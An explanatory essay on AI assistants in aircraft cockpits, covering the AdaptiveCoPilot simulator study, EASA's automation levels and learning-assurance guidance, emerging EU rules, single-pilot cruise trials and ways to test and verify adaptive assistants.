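When a hand-written task model is wrong, an engineer can read it to find the error. For example, the entry for the landing check lists its steps, the latest time to start it and any exceptions. If an exception is missing, the engineer adds it and retests the parts that depend on it. In a learned model, whatever it has learned about landing checks is spread over a huge number of internal values, and retraining it to correct one mistake can change its answers elsewhere.

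Explanations also become less reliable. When a rule-based planner displays "missile site covers the southern valley", that text comes from the rule that rejected the route. A language model can write an equally convincing reason, but that reason is also generated text and may not match the process that produced the advice.

A sensible compromise is to use learned models for input and conversation and keep a readable task model between them. Suppose a language model processes 50 radio calls during a flight and misreads 2 per cent of them, which is one call per flight. If its output goes into a readable plan, a valley wrongly marked as closed appears on the map and the crew can delete it, whereas a single model that turns speech directly into a route would show them only an odd route. With this compromise, the assistant can still plan only with the tasks that engineers have written down. EASA,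 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, notes that some applicants are already returning to knowledge-based methods because of aviation's high safety standards.

Software separate from the learned model should also hold the list of tasks the machine is allowed to do, and block any command outside it. Training can make the model likely to keep to the list, but does not guarantee that it will.

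### A language model in a simulated cockpit

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveCoPilot*, tested a language model that adapted its guidance to pilots' brain activity. In virtual reality, the pilots worked through nine procedures from a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist. Forehead sensors used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Separate software used these readings to classify each pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded.

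The language model was a compressed version of Microsoft's small Phi-3. It received the last ten seconds of these classifications, along with the pilot's current task and gaze direction. Its instructions contained worked examples, 28 written strategies for adapting the guidance, and material from the helicopter's manual. The model selected how to present the next step (as text, speech, a ghostly hand pointing at the right switch, or a combination) and how much detail to give. It was supposed to give an overloaded pilot only the essentials, mostly as visual cues, and an underloaded pilot more detail in several forms.

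A conventional task tree, built from the checklist, detected errors and tracked which steps the pilot had done. The language model only chose the form of the help and worded it, so it did less than the description "AI copilot" suggests.

Eight licensed pilots, one of whom flew Black Hawks, tried three versions: the checklist with error alerts but no guidance, guidance in a randomly chosen form, and the adaptive guidance.

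| Measure | Adaptive guidance compared with checklist | Adaptive compared with random guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory in the "optimal" state | More often | More often |
| Attention in the "optimal" state | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Perception in the "optimal" state | More often | Less often |
| Errors | More | No clear difference |
| Completion time | No clear difference | No clear difference |

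Wen and colleagues estimate that pilots made about 55 per cent more errors with the adaptive guidance than with the checklist. They claim faster completion in the abstract and conclusion, but their analysis showed no statistically significant difference in time. They suspect that the guidance made the pilots complacent. The random version led to about as many errors as the adaptive one, which fits that explanation.

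The improvement in working memory is hard to interpret because the classifier that controlled the guidance was also used to measure its success, and it rated pilots as being in a better state while they were making more mistakes. The reported certainty is probably too high, because the software classified each pilot many times a second, and thousands of readings from a few people are weak evidence about other pilots. Some of the brain data from two of the eight pilots were unusable.

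The language model, Phi-3, consistently confused poor attention with poor perception, and also confused what to do in each case. A table of rules would not have mixed them up, so a designer could reasonably ask what the model added to the 28 written strategies. Phi-3 is small by current standards, and a larger model might do better, but that would need another test.

The pilots still liked the system. The two Black Hawk experts thought it would suit trainees, but that experienced pilots wouldn't use it in normal operations. Several participants wanted to keep the paper checklist in case the system failed.

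### Cooperation and collaboration in EASA's guidance

EASA has to decide what evidence would justify putting such a system in a civil aircraft. Its guidance, a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024, first classifies systems by how much they do themselves.

| Level | What the machine does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provides information or supports a decision | Decides and carries out every action |
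| 2A, "cooperation" | Decides or acts within a preset division of tasks | Directs, oversees and can override at any time |
| 2B, "collaboration" | Shares a goal and a picture of the situation, and re-divides tasks in real time | Oversees and can override at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | None |

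EASA uses "cooperation" for the weaker arrangement, Level 2A, in which the machine helps the pilot with the pilot's own goal and the two need not share an understanding of the situation. Level 2B is much closer to the co-agency that the Munich group wants. One assistant can span several levels. Brand and Schulte's system works at Level 1 when it gives a hint, but when it takes over a task because the crew is overloaded, it changes the division of work during the flight, which resembles Level 2B.

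EASA distinguishes an allocation scheme from an allocation pattern. The scheme is the full set of tasks that could be assigned to the machine, and the pattern is the set it has at a given moment. EASA's example is a system that manages altitude. Its scheme might include moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending the flaps, setting the autopilot's altitude and setting the thrust, but nothing unrelated to altitude. Its pattern in cruise might be only to manage speed to hold altitude. The pattern might also include flaps and thrust in the initial climb.

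The scheme is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B. The pattern is preset at Level 2A but changes during operation at Level 2B. A Level 2B assistant may therefore take over the flaps when the pilot is busy, but it may answer the radio only if the scheme included that task from the start.

EASA also wants each task to be separate and complete, so that the pilot and the machine never have the same task at once. In its example of a descent, the machine manages the speed with throttle and airbrakes while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim. These tasks affect each other, because lowering the nose makes the aircraft accelerate, which changes what the machine must do to manage the speed. A clear division of tasks prevents the pilot and the machine from operating the same control at once, but their separate actions can still have conflicting effects on the aircraft.

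The user remains accountable for the operation at Levels 1 and 2, which EASA considers no change from current practice. This is easy to accept when the system only offers a hint, but harder when a Level 2B system reassigns tasks faster than the pilot can follow. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and says authorities should ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal situations.

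### How critical may a learned part be?

Aviation engineers assign each piece of software an assurance level according to the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for failures that could be catastrophic, B for hazardous ones, C for major ones and D for minor ones. The higher the level, the more evidence the developer has to provide.

For now, EASA intends to accept learned components only if they contain no parts at level A or B, or at the two highest levels used in air traffic management. Models that learn from unlabelled data can go no higher than level D. Designers also can't lower the level of a part inside a learned component, as they sometimes can in conventional systems when another part provides a backup.

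This probably rules out a learned model that controls the landing gear by itself near the ground, but not one that reminds the pilot to lower it. A missed reminder leaves the crew no worse off than without the assistant, unless they have come to depend on it. A designer could use a learned model to detect that the pilot has failed to lower the gear, and conventional software to decide whether to lower it.

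EASA's limit is only as reliable as the failure classification it uses. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS, the function involved in the 737 MAX crashes, as "major". A learned component with the same classification could have fallen within the limit.

The guidance also covers only models that are "frozen" when the authority approves them, so it excludes an assistant that keeps learning each pilot's habits in service. It excludes reinforcement learning too, in which software improves by trial and error for a reward. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to finish training language models, so even a frozen language model may not fit the 2024 guidance well.

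### Rules that are still being written

None of this guidance is yet a binding rule. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, they set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, meant to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

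EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 and symbolic AI, which includes hand-written rules and plans. The addition of symbolic AI means that the inspectable task models of assistants in the Munich tradition may also need AI-specific evidence.

The AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Stand-alone uses include safety components in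 the supply of electricity, so the earlier date could apply to an assistant in a grid control room.

The AI Act applies these duties to civil aviation indirectly, by requiring the EU to take them into account when it writes aviation rules, so EASA is writing its own. How soon an airliner can use an assistant will therefore depend on EASA's timetable. Most of the assistants that crews have tested were for military aircraft, and neither EASA's rules nor the AI Act covers systems used only for military purposes.

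Developers are already building these systems, though the rules are not final. AVweb reports that FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, was a finalist in a competition EASA held in September 2026. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot remains the decision-maker, which would make it a Level 1 system, the easiest kind to approve. AVweb's article gives no results from tests with crews.

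### Could an assistant stand in for a sleeping pilot?

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly a large airliner alone during part of the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights could carry fewer pilots. The lone pilot would depend on machines to do much of what the second pilot does now. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit throughout.

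*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports a study conducted partly in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Nine crews dealt with a passenger who fell ill and, on another flight, with the failure of two hydraulic systems. In both cases one pilot started alone, called the other back, and then had to manage for 15 minutes while the returning pilot was supposed to be waking up.

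All nine lone pilots correctly carried out the checklist actions for the hydraulic failures. But three of them rated their mental workload at 8.1, 10 and 10 out of 10, even though the autopilot was working throughout. One accidentally switched the autopilot off seconds after the first failure, and noticed only because this triggered another alarm. In the medical scenario, one pilot chose a diversion airport that was closed. He discovered the mistake himself while explaining his decision to his colleague, who had just returned.

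That last case suggests a modest job for an assistant, which is to listen and ask questions while a pilot works through a problem. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch recommend that lone pilots explain a problem aloud, if necessary to a rubber duck on top of the instrument panel. A language model could at least ask questions in response, although a database is enough to find out that an airport is closed.

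The 15-minute rule did not work well. In the hydraulic scenario, six of the nine returning pilots helped before the 15 minutes were up, and in the medical one five did. The returning pilots had not really been asleep, so the trials did not test how well a drowsy pilot would have helped. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, cite research in which the effects of waking lasted up to 35 minutes.

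A machine would also have to detect if the lone pilot collapsed. Rutten and colleagues mention a simulation study in which another pilot needed 90 seconds on average to notice this, and conclude that available sensors are less accurate than another pilot, especially when the lone pilot is only partly impaired. Software could look for illogical control inputs instead, but in cruise a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time. Losing cabin pressure would be worse, because at 35,000 feet people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask.

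Based on this work, EASA concluded that nobody can sufficiently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety with current cockpits. It named the main problems as detecting incapacitation, fatigue, recovery from sleep, cross-checking, and physical needs such as going to the toilet. The study did not test an assistant system, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so it does not rule out that a future assistant could do the job. It describes the job well, and the hardest part is cross-checking every decision, since software can anticipate only some of them.

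EASA now wants the benefit of a "Smart Cockpit", with functions that reduce workload and monitor the pilots, to be shown first in normal two-pilot flying. This is a safe way to gather experience because the second pilot can catch what the machine misses, but for the same reason it won't show how a pilot behaves with only the machine.

### Why an adaptive assistant is hard to verify

Engineers write down what conventional software must do and trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. They rely on this partly because testing alone cannot prove that dangerous errors are rare enough. Suppose an assistant is allowed to cause a serious problem at most once in 100,000 flying hours. To be 95 per cent confident from testing alone that it meets this limit, engineers would need about 300,000 hours without a serious problem, which is 34 years of continuous operation.

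Requirements are much harder to trace in a learned model, because no line of code corresponds to a requirement. EASA therefore proposes "learning assurance", which focuses more on the data and the training process. The developer has to show that the data represent the conditions in which the system will work, and that the model performs well on data not used in training and continues to do so under small disturbances.

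Training data must cover combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately. A model that reads pilots' gaze might have plenty of training data from night flights and from pilots with night-vision goggles, but if all the goggles data came from a bright laboratory, it has no examples of pilots using goggles at night. EASA asks developers to define such dependencies between conditions when they describe where the system may operate.

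Changing the division of tasks multiplies the cases to test. If each of 20 tasks can belong to either the pilot or the machine, there are 2²⁰ possible patterns, or more than a million. A Level 2A system with three preset patterns has only six possible changes between them. This is a strong practical argument for Level 2A, even if Level 2B would help more on a difficult flight. Designers can also compromise by letting the assistant choose in real time among a dozen tested patterns.

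The pilot is a bigger difficulty, because pilot and assistant react to each other. Engineers can replay recordings of old flights to check whether a camera system recognises a runway, since the runway doesn't respond. But if a new assistant gives a hint 60 seconds before landing, recordings made without it don't show how the pilot would react. People also change over months. Pilots may begin to wait for the hints, so a result from the first week may no longer hold a year later, even though the model is frozen.

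It is often unclear what the assistant should have done. Two experts can look at the same minute of flight and disagree about whether the pilot needed help. Until someone defines when an operator counts as overloaded, no one can test the requirement "intervenes when the operator is overloaded".

### Which tests would help?

The first step is to describe the job. EASA asks for a list of users, tasks and scenarios, including scenarios in which the system is not working properly. The SafeTeam Consortium similarly proposes analysing the existing tasks, dividing them between people and machine, and then assessing the risks of that division.

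An assistant can then run silently on ordinary flights, recording what it would have done without showing the crew anything. This is an easy way to count false alarms, and it suits EASA's plan to gather experience with two pilots. The recordings would show, for example, how often the assistant would have taken over a task that the pilot was about to do anyway, but they cannot show whether a hint would have helped.

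That requires crews to fly with the assistant in a simulator, and some of the faults should be in the assistant. Researchers could feed it a false reading that the pilot is overloaded, or a misheard radio call, and measure how long the crew take to notice and whether they can undo the result. AdaptiveCoPilot's comparison with random guidance is also worth copying. Random guidance improved perception even more than adaptive guidance did, so without the comparison Wen and colleagues might have credited the improvement to the adaptation.

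Independent checks can partly compensate for the lack of proof about a learned model. A small conventional program can test every command against the allocation scheme and a few hard conditions, such as the maximum speed for lowering the landing gear. Engineers can verify this program with established methods, and it works the same way with any model. But it can only block forbidden commands, so it won't catch a model that fails to mention a forgotten checklist or highlights the wrong problem.

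Under a related EASA principle, a software tool used by an aviation organisation may need no approval of its own if someone independently verifies all its output. This is rarely possible in a cockpit, because the assistant is most useful when the crew have no time to check.

Testing also has to continue after approval. EASA wants systems to record data for monitoring their safety in service and for investigating accidents. A model that was accurate when the authority approved it may gradually become less so as procedures, threats and crews' habits change. Someone then has to decide how much change is too much, and whether the assistant should stay in use while engineers retrain and retest it.
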